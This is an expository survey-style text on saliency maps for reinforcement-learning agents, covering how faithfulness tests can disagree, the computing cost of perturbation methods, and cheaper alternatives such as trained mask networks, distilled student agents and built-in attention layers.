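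When random pixels hid the screen, most of the leads disappeared. For the Q-value in Pac-Man, occlusion fell to 0.54, and only RISE (1.10) did better than random maps (0.85). For the advantage, random maps had the highest average in Frostbite (0.40) and Space Invaders (0.89), but they beat the next-best method by only 0.02 in each game. The areas for random maps in Space Invaders had a standard deviation of 4.2, so even with 1,000 independent states their average would have a standard error of about 0.13. Such small margins don't show that random maps are better, but the results do suggest that the methods did no better than chance.

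Huber and colleagues then changed how two of the methods altered the screen, using grey squares for occlusion and blurred spots for SARFA. The next table compares the versions.

| Map | Pac-Man, black test | Pac-Man, random test | Frostbite, black test | Frostbite, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value: occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Q-value: occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.54 |
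| Q-value: random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Advantage: SARFA, black | 1.70 | −0.74 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Advantage: SARFA, blur | 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Advantage: random map | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Changing the squares from black to grey took occlusion from far above random maps to slightly below them when the test used black, and did the reverse when the test used random pixels. A likely reason is that a black square changes nothing on a black background, so the background gets a score of zero. This does no harm when the test also uses black, because the background is already in place. When the test uses random pixels, the background has to be restored too, but its pixels all have the same score, so the map gives no order for restoring them. A grey square does change a black background, and random pixels average out to grey.

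This does not explain why blurring also suited the random test, since a blur leaves an even background unchanged. Huber and colleagues had expected blurring to reduce dependence on the choice of colour and were surprised that it did not.

No method did well in all four versions. RISE came closest, but it was considerably worse than occlusion or SARFA with a suitable alteration. Huber and colleagues had tuned each method's settings on the insertion test, so the figures show how well each method can do after being fitted to this test. They recommend deciding on a precise question before choosing a method. For Pac-Man, SARFA with black circles shows which objects' presence affected the choice of action, and occlusion with black squares shows which objects' presence affected the estimated value of the state.

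### Can a test of faithfulness be trusted?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, had already raised doubts about tests of this kind. They trained an image classifier and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector by removing pixels and recording how the classifier's confidence changed. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, the best method depended on whether they replaced the pixels with the dataset's average colour or with random colours. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, the order of the methods largely reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. An edge detector ignores the network, so a test that scores it highly does not measure faithfulness alone.

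They also checked whether each test ranked the methods consistently from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value was 0.48. An average over many images is therefore a poor guide to which method is more faithful for a particular image. The agents' results also varied: occlusion's area of 3.08 in Pac-Man had a standard deviation of 3.2 across states, so its lead on average does not guarantee a better map of any single decision.

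Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one dataset, and they present their results as proof only that such tests can be unreliable. They advise using several tests and looking for the reasons when they disagree. Huber and colleagues followed this advice with their four versions and random baseline. Their explanation for the disagreement between Q-value and advantage is convincing because these are different quantities. The disagreement between black and random pixels is harder to defend as the result of asking two useful questions, and they concede that it may be a flaw in the methods.

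Testing maps against a known right answer would avoid much of this trouble. Researchers who study image classifiers sometimes add artificial features that a network must use, then check whether the maps highlight them. Huber and colleagues doubt that this transfers easily to agents, which have no fixed dataset to modify and whose long-term decisions might be affected by such features in unclear ways. But the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues used are similar to such features. An insertion test on agents trained with those pixels could show whether maps that highlight them get the largest areas under the insertion curve.

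In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to resolve the conflict between tests mathematically. They express ten faithfulness metrics, including insertion and deletion, in a common form and prove that one kind of map would be optimal on all of them. In such a map, if removing one group of features has a larger effect than removing another, the first group's scores must add up to more. The proof assumes that such a map exists, but redundancy between features can make it impossible. Suppose removing either feature 1 or feature 2 has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 1. Removing feature 3 lowers it by 0.3, with or without feature 1. Feature 3 then needs a higher score than feature 2, because removing it alone has a larger effect. But removing features 1 and 2 together has a larger effect than removing features 1 and 3, so feature 2 would also need a higher score than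 feature 3, which is a contradiction.

Recent work on medical images suggests that better ways of removing pixels could help more. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. The score in their deletion test is an area, and smaller is better. When they replaced image patches with black, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and random maps scored 0.355. When they blocked the patches inside the network's attention layers, so that the network did not process them at all, random maps scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. The same two methods led with every kind of replacement, and the differences between them were small. The kind of replacement mostly affected how clearly the test separated good maps from random ones.

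Blocking patches this way avoids showing the network a strange colour, but it requires a transformer, which processes an image as separate patches linked by attention. The DQN agents have no attention layers, so an investigator has to replace the removed pixels with something. Poolpol and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM lost most of its advantage when they averaged its maps over all possible diagnoses, with its area rising from 0.336 to 0.475. The blur method similarly mixes actions by adding up the changes in every Q-value.

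## What one map costs to compute

An Atari agent's network is small and takes a millisecond or two to run, so the time needed to compute a saliency map depends mainly on how many times the method runs the network. Some methods need one forward and one backward pass, while others need thousands of forward passes.

### Counting the passes

A plain gradient map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, as do guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. The backward pass takes only a small multiple of the forward pass's compute, however many inputs there are.

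Integrated gradients repeats this pair of passes for every step along the path, and SmoothGrad repeats it for every noisy copy of the screen. In *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2023) used 50 steps and 20 copies, so each map took 100 passes with integrated gradients and 40 with SmoothGrad.

A perturbation map takes one forward pass for each altered screen, plus one for the original. If the screen is W pixels wide and high, and the altered spots are k pixels apart, the number of altered screens is

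(W / k)²

so halving the spacing quadruples the cost. For Greydanus and colleagues, W is 80 and k is 5, which gives their 16² = 256 passes. A 2,000-frame episode takes 512,000, and scoring every pixel would have taken 12.8 million.

However, each of these passes returns all the network's outputs. An investigator who stores them can use the same 256 passes to map every action and the critic's value, and can apply either the squared-change score or SARFA. A backward pass explains only one output, so separate gradient maps for 18 actions take 18 backward passes, still far fewer than 256.

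For RISE and LIME, the user chooses the number of altered screens. The random error in a RISE map is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks, so halving the error takes four times as many masks. Exact Shapley values take far more computation, because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature.

To find out what a recurrent agent remembers, one can blur the same spot in the last ten screens, which takes ten passes per spot instead of one, or 2,560 for a map of the whole screen.

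### Seconds per map on one graphics card

Huber and colleagues timed their five methods on a single TITAN X graphics card (GPU), averaging over ten game states. Their screens were 84 by 84 pixels, so non-overlapping patches 1, 2 and 3 pixels wide give 7,056, 1,764 and 784 altered screens. Dividing the time per map by these counts gives the time per pass. For the blur method and SARFA, the size is instead both the radius of each spot and the spacing between spots.

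| Method and setting | Passes | Time per map | Time per pass | Tuning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 1 pixel | 7,056 | 10.94 s | 1.6 ms | 6.76 |
| Occlusion, 2 pixels | 1,764 | 2.80 s | 1.6 ms | 2.33 |
| SARFA, black, 1 pixel | 7,056 | 12.05 s | 1.7 ms | 7.03 |
| SARFA, black, 2 pixels | 1,764 | 3.00 s | 1.7 ms | 1.46 |
| Blur, 1 pixel | 7,056 | 22.84 s | 3.2 ms | 2.21 |
| Blur, 2 pixels | 1,764 | 5.79 s | 3.3 ms | 3.08 |
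| Blur, 3 pixels | 784 | 2.62 s | 3.3 ms | 0.94 |
| RISE, 3,000 masks | 3,000 | 5.09 s | 1.7 ms | 3.21 |
| RISE, 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 1.54 s | 1.5 ms | 2.66 |
| LIME, Quickshift, 3,000 samples | 3,000 | 11.38 s | 3.8 ms | 6.24 |
| LIME, Quickshift, 1,500 samples | 1,500 | 2.75 s | 1.8 ms | 4.23 |

Each pass takes about 1.6 ms for occlusion and 3.3 ms for blurring, and patch size hardly changes these times. One-pixel maps take four times as long as two-pixel maps because they need four times as many passes.

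About half the blur method's time goes into preparing the blurred screens. The method takes 1.7 ms longer per pass than occlusion, although both use the same network. SARFA slows to a similar extent, to 3.4 ms per pass, when it blurs the screen instead of blackening it. The scoring formula doesn't explain the difference, because SARFA's more complicated formula adds only about 0.1 ms to occlusion's time. A faster way of blurring would therefore help about as much as a faster network.

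LIME doesn't fit the pattern. With Quickshift segmentation and 2,500 samples, one map took 9.57 s or 4.46 s, depending on how finely Quickshift divided the screen, because more superpixels make the regression larger. With Felzenszwalb segmentation, the slowest setting took 33.64 s per map.

### Finer maps and the three-second limit

The tuning score in the table comes from the insertion test, which restores a map's highest-ranked pixels first. Huber and colleagues averaged the areas for black and random pixels, standardised the averages for Q-values and advantages separately, and added the two results. A map that scores 6 is therefore not necessarily twice as faithful as one that scores 3. The researchers also appear to have standardised the results for each method separately, in which case readers can use the scores to compare settings of one method but not to compare different methods.

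Finer patches raised occlusion's score from 2.33 to 6.76 and helped SARFA with black circles even more. But the blur method did worse with a radius of 1 than with a radius of 2, even though the smaller radius took four times as long. It may have done worse because such a small blur leaves most of an object in place.

Some of occlusion's improvement may also come from the black version of the insertion test, which restores single pixels on a black screen. This is nearly the reverse of blackening single pixels, so the one-pixel map is well suited to the test. Greydanus and colleagues' objection to gradients also applies to this map. A one-pixel patch never hides a whole ball, so the map may understate how much the ball matters if the network can recognise it from its remaining pixels.

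Huber and colleagues used only settings that took up to about three seconds per map, to keep the methods comparable and finish the final experiment in a reasonable time. This limit excluded the best-scoring setting of every method, including all three versions of LIME. The blur method's score fell from 3.08 to 0.94, while LIME with SLIC superpixels fell only from 3.99 to 3.86. The published comparison therefore applies to maps computed within about three seconds, and some methods might have ranked differently with more time.

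### The cost of choosing settings

Every perturbation method has settings to choose, such as patch size, colour or the number of masks. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations on ten states, or 49,180 maps. At three seconds per map, this would take 41 hours, and trying every combination on the 1,000 states of the final test would take 171 days.

To choose the ten states, they first ranked 28 fast versions of occlusion on 1,000 Pac-Man states. They then compared 22 sets of ten states, some random and some selected for importance and variety, to find the one that best reproduced that ranking. The rankings from the best set had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking for advantages and 0.95 for Q-values. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of 22 sets. They also cover only occlusion in one game, so the ten states may be less reliable for tuning LIME or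 RISE, or for choosing settings for Breakout.

Testing the maps adds computing time. At the settings that met the limit, one map from each of the seven versions (LIME counts as three) takes 16.5 s in total, so 1,000 states from each of four games take about 18 hours. The weight-randomisation test repeats the map after randomising each of the network's five layers, so it needs six maps per state and raises the total to about 110 hours. The insertion test takes little computing time by comparison. It uncovers the screen in 84 steps, so each curve takes about 84 passes, and the same passes provide both the Q-value and the advantage.

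### What batching and faster hardware change

The altered screens do not depend on one another, so a GPU can process many of them together in a batch. Batching helps small networks most, because a single screen leaves much of the GPU idle and much of the time is overhead. *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) measured this overhead while training Atari agents. An agent waited 108 ms on average for its network's output, but only 10% of that was the GPU's calculation. The program spent the rest collecting a batch and calling the prediction function. A saliency method would avoid some of that delay because all its altered screens can be ready at once.

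In *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a DGX-1 server with eight GPUs ran a small Atari network on about 30,000 to 38,000 screens per second while also simulating the games. At that rate, the 7,056 passes of a one-pixel occlusion map would take about 0.2 s instead of 10.94 s. The comparison is rough because the hardware and the network were different.

Batching also reduces the slowdown from computing gradients. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* reports timings for a simulated console rather than an agent's network. On a single GTX 1080 Ti, computing gradients roughly halved the speed when one game ran at a time, but reduced it by only about 5% when thousands ran together. In image classification, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) measured 0.006 s for a plain gradient map and 0.007 s for integrated gradients on ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network. The times are so close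 that the steps of integrated gradients almost certainly ran as a batch. Occlusion took 238 s per image on the same network, about 40,000 times as long as the plain gradient.

Faster hardware and batching reduce the time per pass but not the number of passes, and larger networks can offset the gain. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), moving from ResNet18 to ResNet101 raised the time for an occlusion map from 36 s to 123 s, and for a RISE map from 2.8 s to 10.3 s. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports about 1.6 ms per step for integrated gradients on ResNet101 with a much newer GPU, an A100, even with images in batches of 64. At that rate, 50 steps would take about 80 ms.

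### Robot policies

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed timings for a large policy in *Embodied Interpretability*. They studied π0.5, a robot policy that takes three camera images and a written instruction and outputs a series of arm movements. They fine-tuned it on recorded demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but this doesn't affect how much computation a map takes. Their method, which resembles RISE, blurs random parts of the images, measures the squared change in the predicted movements, and scores each part by the average change when it is blurred.

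One run of the policy took 0.079 s. A map took 2.59 s with 50 masks, 5.18 s with 100, and about 10.35 s with 200. Even with batching, each mask took 0.052 s, only a third less than a separate run, probably because a network of this size keeps the GPU busy even with a single input. Blurring each of the 768 image patches in turn would take about 40 s at the same rate.

Zhang and colleagues chose 100 masks because this gave the lowest error on their own measure, which compares the policy's actions before and after masking. The error was 0.0037 with 100 masks and 0.0053 with 200. This is strange because averaging over more random masks should estimate the same quantity more precisely, so their measure probably reflects something other than the precision of the map.

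Other robot policies are slower. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) measured 282.5 ms for one forward pass on an RTX 3090 with the network compiled into faster code, and 515.4 ms without compiling. At these speeds, a map that needs 256 passes, run one after another, would take about 72 s with compiling and 132 s without.

A robot policy can sometimes generate many outputs from the same input in much less time than it would take to generate each one separately. In *SentryVLA* (2026), a policy took 121 ms to generate one candidate movement and 360 ms to generate 20, because all the candidates shared the same processing of the images and instruction. Perturbation methods can't save time this way because they change the images, so the policy has to repeat that processing for every altered input.

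### Recorded games and live decisions

These methods are usually fast enough for auditing recorded games. At 3.3 ms per blurred screen, the 512,000 passes for a 2,000-frame episode take about 28 minutes, while one-pixel occlusion would take about six hours. Investigators can also save time by explaining only a sample of decisions. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with Zhang and colleagues' method on 200 decisions by navigation agents that follow written instructions.

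Skipping frames also saves time. Zhang and colleagues' procedure can compute maps at regular intervals and interpolate those in between. This works if the map changes gradually, but it would blur a sudden change like the one in Breakout, where the critic's map began to highlight a tunnel within a single frame.

A live explanation has to be ready before the next decision, or it will describe a past situation. Xing and colleagues had this problem with a simulated car that received a camera image every 0.05 s. The blur method took 0.97 s per map on an RTX 2080 Ti, so about 19 more images arrived before each map was ready. When they overlaid the maps on the current images, the highlights trailed behind the other vehicles. For π0.5, which plans new movements every 0.4 s, a map with 100 masks would arrive about 13 decisions late.

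In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the 256 passes of the original blur method impractical for real-time use. This is true for a large robot policy, with or without batching, but not for all small networks. An Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame, at 60 frames per second, has 67 ms between decisions. Without batching, that is enough time for about 40 occlusion passes, which would cover a coarse grid of 6 by 6 patches. At the DGX-1's rate, 256 passes would take less than 10 ms, plus the time to blur the screens.

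Plain gradients take 0.0021 s per map for the simulated car, well within the deadline, but Xing and colleagues found these maps noisy and hard to interpret. In a simple grid game, they scored each method by how well its maps separated the agent and its target from empty tiles. Guided backpropagation, which needs only one backward pass, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.993, compared with 0.989 for the blur method and 0.840 for plain gradients. This score depends on the researchers' assumptions about which objects matter, so it does not test faithfulness. Guided backpropagation also failed the weight-randomisation test on image classifiers.

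Computing a map can also add more time to a running system than it takes on its own. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) timed a driving planner that took 251 ms per step. Computing exact attributions took 62.5 ms when tested separately on stored states, but it added 214 ms per step to the live planner. A small additional network trained to predict the attributions took 8.2 ms on the stored states.

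## Cheaper maps from trained explainers, distilled agents and built-in attention

The driving planner's additional network, which predicts attributions in 8.2 ms, moves most of the computation for a map into a single training run. Researchers have done the same for game-playing and driving agents by training a second network to produce the maps, copying the agent into a new network with clearer gradients, or building an attention layer into the agent. A map then takes about one pass, but it comes from an added or substituted network and may not describe the original agent.

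### A second network that draws masks

Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, wanted to leave the agent alone, because retraining it to be explainable could change its behaviour. They also objected that perturbation methods start from scratch on every screen and learn nothing from earlier ones. Their method, VisionMask, trains a separate network, the explainer, as follows:

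1. Record about 10,000 screens from the agent's games, with the action a that the agent chose on each.
2. Give a screen s to the explainer, which outputs one mask for each possible action. Every pixel of a mask has a value between 0 (hide) and 1 (show). Call the mask for the chosen action m.
3. Make two altered screens, s ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m), which shows the selected region, and s ⊙ (1 − m) + r ⊙ m, which shows the rest. The reference image r fills in the hidden pixels.
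4. Run the agent on both, which gives action probabilities p for the selected region and q for the rest.
5. Adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the loss

L = −(1/K) · ln p(a) + (1/K) · Σₖ q(k) ln q(k) + 0.3 · size + roughness + 0.01 · ‖θ‖²

K is the number of actions and θ denotes the explainer's weights. The first term is low if the agent still chooses a when it receives only the selected region. The second is lowest if the agent rates all actions equally when it receives only the rest of the screen. The size term keeps the masks small, and the roughness term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Training needs gradients that pass through the agent, but the agent's weights stay fixed.

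In the toy agent, with softmax probabilities and r = 0, the displayed score affects neither p nor q, so the size term pushes its mask value to 0 and VisionMask ignores it, as SARFA does. A mask value of 1 for the ball would remove it from the second screen, and the agent would then prefer to go right instead of being indifferent. Together, the first two terms are lowest at a mask value of 0.75, which leaves a quarter of the ball in the "irrelevant" part. Real agents may also prefer one action when they receive no useful information, and the loss penalizes the mask for that preference.

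### How often the agent repeats its action

Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on publicly available agents for Super Mario Bros. and three Atari games. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent chose the same action when it received only the masked screen. The last two columns average this rate over actions, so rare actions count as much as common ones.

| Game | VisionMask | RISE | LIME | Blur | SARFA | VisionMask, by action | RISE, by action |
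|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 90.8 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 70.1 | 32.5 |
| Enduro | 90.6 | 90.3 | 88.1 | 27.4 | 27.9 | 55.4 | 52.5 |
| Seaquest | 95.3 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 44.6 | 44.8 | 48.8 | 28.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97.7 | 92.6 | 84.5 | 46.2 | 42.4 | 86.6 | 55.9 |

VisionMask has the highest rate in every game, though its lead over RISE in Enduro is negligible. In Seaquest it preserves 95.3% of all decisions but only 48.8% when each action counts equally, so it does much better on common actions than on rare ones. An agent that usually takes the same action might score well even with a blank screen, but the comparison includes no blank or random masks.

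The low figures for the blur method and SARFA are probably weak evidence about the methods themselves. Neither is designed to produce masks, so the results depend heavily on how one converts their scores into visibility. A rate of 16.9% suggests that the masks hid most of the screen. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the two methods' maps included almost every pixel, but such a mask would leave the screen nearly unchanged, and the agent would repeat its action almost every time.

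The test also closely matches VisionMask's training objective. The researchers trained VisionMask with reference images that resembled each game's background, because black and blurred ones did not give clear masks, and in Mario and Enduro they adapted the references to each screen. They used the same references in the insertion and deletion tests. VisionMask had the best insertion score in all four games, but SARFA had a better deletion score in Enduro (0.333 against 0.349, where lower is better) and Ms. Pac-Man (0.188 against 0.196). Huber and colleagues had already found that such rankings can reverse when the replacement colour changes.

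Some examples go beyond repeating the action. In one Mario scene, the mask highlighted two Piranha Plants and the agent moved left. When the researchers removed one plant, the agent jumped right. In another scene, removing a brick wall changed the action, but removing the ground behind Mario did not. These checks are useful because they predict a change in behaviour, but the researchers present only a handful.

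### What the second network adds

VisionMask took 10 seconds to produce masks for 970 Mario screens on an A40 graphics card. RISE took 52 minutes and LIME almost 26 hours. In the Atari games, VisionMask was about 50 times faster than RISE.

These times exclude training, which went through 8,000 screens 36 times for the Enduro explainer and 136 times for the Ms. Pac-Man one. Each example needs two altered screens, so training took 576,000 passes through the agent for Enduro and about 2.2 million for Ms. Pac-Man. At 256 passes per map, that would be enough for 2,250 and 8,500 blur maps. The total computation is higher, because training also needs backward passes and the explainer is itself a large image network. VisionMask makes sense for someone who wants many thousands of maps of one agent, or needs them quickly, but not for someone who wants a few dozen.

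This method still explains the original agent, but the map is now another network's prediction. A user can check each mask with one extra pass by running the agent on the masked screen. In Mario, about one mask in eleven would fail this check. Passing shows that the visible region is enough to produce the action, but not that the agent relied on that region when it had the whole screen. For example, if either of two enemies would make the agent retreat, a mask that shows only the smaller enemy passes the check and has the advantage of being smaller.

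### Masks that preserve the reward

Yang and colleagues also train a mask network for a fixed agent, but the masked screen has to earn the same reward rather than produce the same action. If π is the agent's policy and R(s, a) the reward for action a in state s, the mask network earns

−(R(s, π(s)) − R(s, π(s ⊙ m)))²

minus a penalty for the size of the mask. The reward comes from the game, which offers no gradient, so they train the mask network by reinforcement learning. Training also requires a simulator that can try both actions from the same state.

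Matching actions and matching rewards gave different maps for an agent that drives in the Duckietown simulator. An action-matching method highlighted the left white, yellow centre and right white lines. The reward-matching masks highlighted only the right white line, unless the left one was the only line in view. Yang and colleagues then removed each line in turn. The agent's return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line, and fell sharply without the right one. They concluded that the yellow line was "redundant attention". A version of their method that matched actions also highlighted the yellow line, so the difference came from the objective, not from the use of reinforcement learning.

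The yellow line may be redundant for the reward, but it seems to help determine the agent's exact steering, which is part of what the network computes. In a further test, masked screens reproduced the agent's actions less well on a road without the yellow line and better on a road with two extra yellow lines. Yang and colleagues also retrained an agent on roads without a yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted the line. They took this as proof that the map was wrong, because the agent had never learned from the line, but a network can respond strongly to something it has never encountered.

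They acknowledge that action matching helps people predict what an agent will do, and they hope that it and reward matching can complement each other. Agents that received only masked screens scored about the same with either method, with 2,802 for reward matching and 2,755 for action matching in Enduro, and 738 and 740 in Space Invaders. The comparison doesn't include the agents' scores on complete screens, so it doesn't show how much the masks reduced performance.

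Reward matching works less well when rewards are rare. Only 1.36% of steps in Pong have a nonzero reward. On most other steps, an empty mask gives the same zero reward as the full screen, and the size penalty favours the empty mask. An extended version of the method compares rewards over several steps, which should reduce the problem.

### A student with readable gradients

Xing and colleagues, whose blur maps arrived too late for a moving car, wanted plain gradient maps that looked like blur maps. Since the original agent's gradients were noisy, they trained a new agent. In policy distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the action probabilities of a teacher, here the original agent. Their method, DIGR, adds a penalty on the student's gradients:

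L = average of (1/N) · Σᵢ [Pᵢ ≤ 0.1] · Gᵢ + 0.01 · average of KL(teacher ‖ student)

Pᵢ is the blur method's score for pixel i in the teacher, and Gᵢ is the size of the student's gradient at that pixel, both scaled to a maximum of 1 in each map. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The penalty pushes the student's gradient towards zero wherever the teacher's blur map is faint. The Kullback–Leibler term keeps the student's action probabilities close to the teacher's on screens from the student's own games.

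The blur maps are needed only for training. The driving task used 2,500 of them, which take about 40 minutes to compute. After training, the student's maps are as fast to compute as any plain gradient map.

On the earlier grid-game test, the student's gradient maps scored 0.997, compared with 0.840 for the teacher's. The average saliency on empty tiles fell from 278.10 to 0.00. These results show that the training worked, but they are not independent evidence of faithfulness, because the penalty removes gradients from places that the blur maps mark as unimportant. When Xing and colleagues raised the penalty's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 in Breakout, the paddle became fainter in the student's map, so the choice of threshold partly determines which objects appear.

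Their definition of the gradient also adds up π(a|s) · ∂π(a|s)/∂sᵢ over all actions before taking the absolute value. This total is half the gradient of the sum of squared probabilities, which measures how concentrated the agent's choice is. With two equally likely actions, the gradient is zero at every pixel, even if a tiny change to the ball would make one action more likely than the other.

### Does the student stand in for the teacher?

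The student's gradients describe the teacher only to the extent that both networks respond the same way to changes in the screen, and matching outputs on familiar screens does not guarantee this. Suppose the toy agent's games only contain ball values of 1 or more. The agent then always goes left, and a student that ignores the ball can match its action probabilities exactly. If the ball's value drops to 0, the agent goes right but the student still goes left. The student's map would correctly show that the ball does not matter to the student, but it would be wrong about the agent.

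Xing and colleagues show that their students reach about the same reward as their teachers, which had a 100% success rate in the grid game and an average score of 320 in Breakout. Similar rewards don't establish how often the two choose the same action, and another result suggests that the networks do differ. When the researchers made small changes to the input to mislead the agents, the students kept much more of their reward than the teachers under all four kinds of attack. Distillation alone helped only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the gradient penalty. This makes the student a more robust agent, but it also means that the student responds differently from the teacher to some slightly altered screens, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand the teacher.

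The problem disappears if the student replaces the teacher, because the student's maps then describe the network driving the car. Xing and colleagues propose their method for systems that have to produce explanations while running. The student's maps don't help an investigator find out why the original agent crashed.

### An attention layer for Atari agents

An agent with built-in attention produces its map while it chooses an action, so the map needs no extra passes. Researchers have to train the agent with the attention layer in place, and the agent often plays worse as a result. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this drop in performance with a small addition to a standard Atari network.

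Their module sits after the last convolutional layer and adds 9% more parameters to the network. For each position i, it computes a positive weight wᵢ, multiplies the features vᵢ by it, and passes wᵢvᵢ to the next layer. To draw a map, they shade the area of the screen that feeds into each position in proportion to its weight. In the standard network, each area is 36 × 36 pixels on an 84 × 84 screen, which makes the maps coarse, so they also designed a network whose positions cover smaller areas. The table gives average scores for five agents of each type, each tested on 8,192 episodes.

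| Game | Standard network | Attention, coarse maps | Attention, fine maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

The coarse version plays about as well as the standard network or better, although its Space Invaders scores have a standard deviation of 13,230. The fine version loses most of its score in BeamRider and more than half in Space Invaders. To fit in memory, it sums the features over all positions, which discards information about where things are. Adding this step to the coarse version also lowered its scores, so it probably explains part of the loss.

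Nikulin and colleagues compared the maps with recordings of where people looked while playing. They report that every model did better than chance and none was a clear winner. But on one measure, where chance is 0, the fine maps scored −0.14 in Ms. Pac-Man and −0.23 in Space Invaders. Agreement with human gaze measures a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness.

### Attention as a bottleneck

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, made attention harder to bypass. Convolutional layers with a memory turn the screen into a grid, where each position has a key kᵢ and a set of values vᵢ. An LSTM, using its state from the previous step, produces four queries, which are lists of numbers that specify what to look for. For each query q, the network computes

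Aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

answer = Σᵢ Aᵢvᵢ

The weights Aᵢ add up to 1 and form the attention map. The LSTM receives the four answers, the queries, and the previous action and reward, but no other information about the current screen. Because the sum discards positions, the researchers attach to each key and value 64 numbers that encode its place in the grid. A query can therefore match a kind of object, a location or both.

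Across 57 Atari games, Mott and colleagues' agent with built-in attention had a median score of 407% of human performance, compared with 285% for a standard network without memory and 45% for one with an LSTM. They also trained versions whose attention did not depend on the LSTM. These did significantly worse in six of seven games but better in Seaquest, where enemies follow a fixed pattern. Researchers who are training a new agent anyway may therefore be able to build in attention without losing performance.

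Researchers tested whether attention affected behaviour by painting an extra fish into the Seaquest screen at a time and place where none appeared in training. The attention map highlighted the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish did not exist in the game, and the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent responds to a new fish and had not just memorised a sequence of moves. It doesn't show whether attention caused the response, which would require setting the attention weights at the fish's position to zero and checking whether the agent still fires.

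### Attention weights compared with post-hoc maps

A bottleneck gives attention weights one clear advantage over a post-hoc map, because values at a position with almost zero weight contribute almost nothing to the answer. Mott and colleagues confirmed that weights in unattended areas were close to zero. The weights can also mark empty places, which a blur map would miss if the area were evenly black. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention that the researchers call "trip-wires" followed the ship on either side, and when a bullet crossed one of them, the ship moved the other way.

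A high attention weight doesn't show how the agent will respond. An enemy can have a large weight whether the agent is about to shoot it or run away from it. A larger weight also doesn't always mean a larger contribution, because the network multiplies each weight by a value. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the attention output, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. The effect of that contribution on the action depends on the layers that follow. A gradient or perturbation map of the chosen action accounts for those layers, but it brings back the noise of gradients or the extra computation of perturbations, which built-in attention was meant to avoid.

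Bastings and Filippova's objection about mixing in earlier layers also applies here. In Mott and colleagues' agent, the values at one position can also contain information from earlier screens. Nikulin and colleagues thought it would be mathematically sounder to trace the weights back to individual pixels with gradients, but they found the result extremely noisy. They therefore shaded whole areas, which shows where information could have come from but not which pixels supplied it.

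Mott and colleagues claim that built-in attention gives more assurance than other saliency methods do that the highlighted regions cause the agent's actions. They also accept that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making". Both statements are reasonable for their own agent, but they don't extend to an agent already trained without the attention bottleneck, which may use a quite different strategy.

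### Attention guided by human gaze

Zhuang and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are often approximations that can miss critical parts of a decision. Their driving agent, AEGIS, has a self-attention layer, which computes a weight for each pair of positions in the image. They recorded 1.2 million frames of gaze data from 20 people driving in virtual reality and trained a network to predict where people look. During the first 500 steps of the agent's training, an extra loss term pulled its attention towards these predictions. After that, the agent could adjust its attention freely.

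The agents then drove in a simulated town they had not trained in. When following another car, AEGIS completed 62% of trials without a collision, compared with 18% for the same network without gaze guidance. For left turns, the rates were 65% and 33%. The results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points for AEGIS in the car-following task.

Human gaze may not be essential to this improvement. In four other scenarios, where parked or passing vehicles hid pedestrians and cars, Zhuang and colleagues also guided attention with class activation maps from a neural network. The success rates were 66%, 72%, 84% and 79% with human gaze and 63%, 63%, 83% and 77% with activation maps. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Random guidance did worse in all four scenarios, so pointing to relevant objects does seem to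 matter. Activation maps roughly doubled the training time, which is a practical reason to prefer the gaze network.

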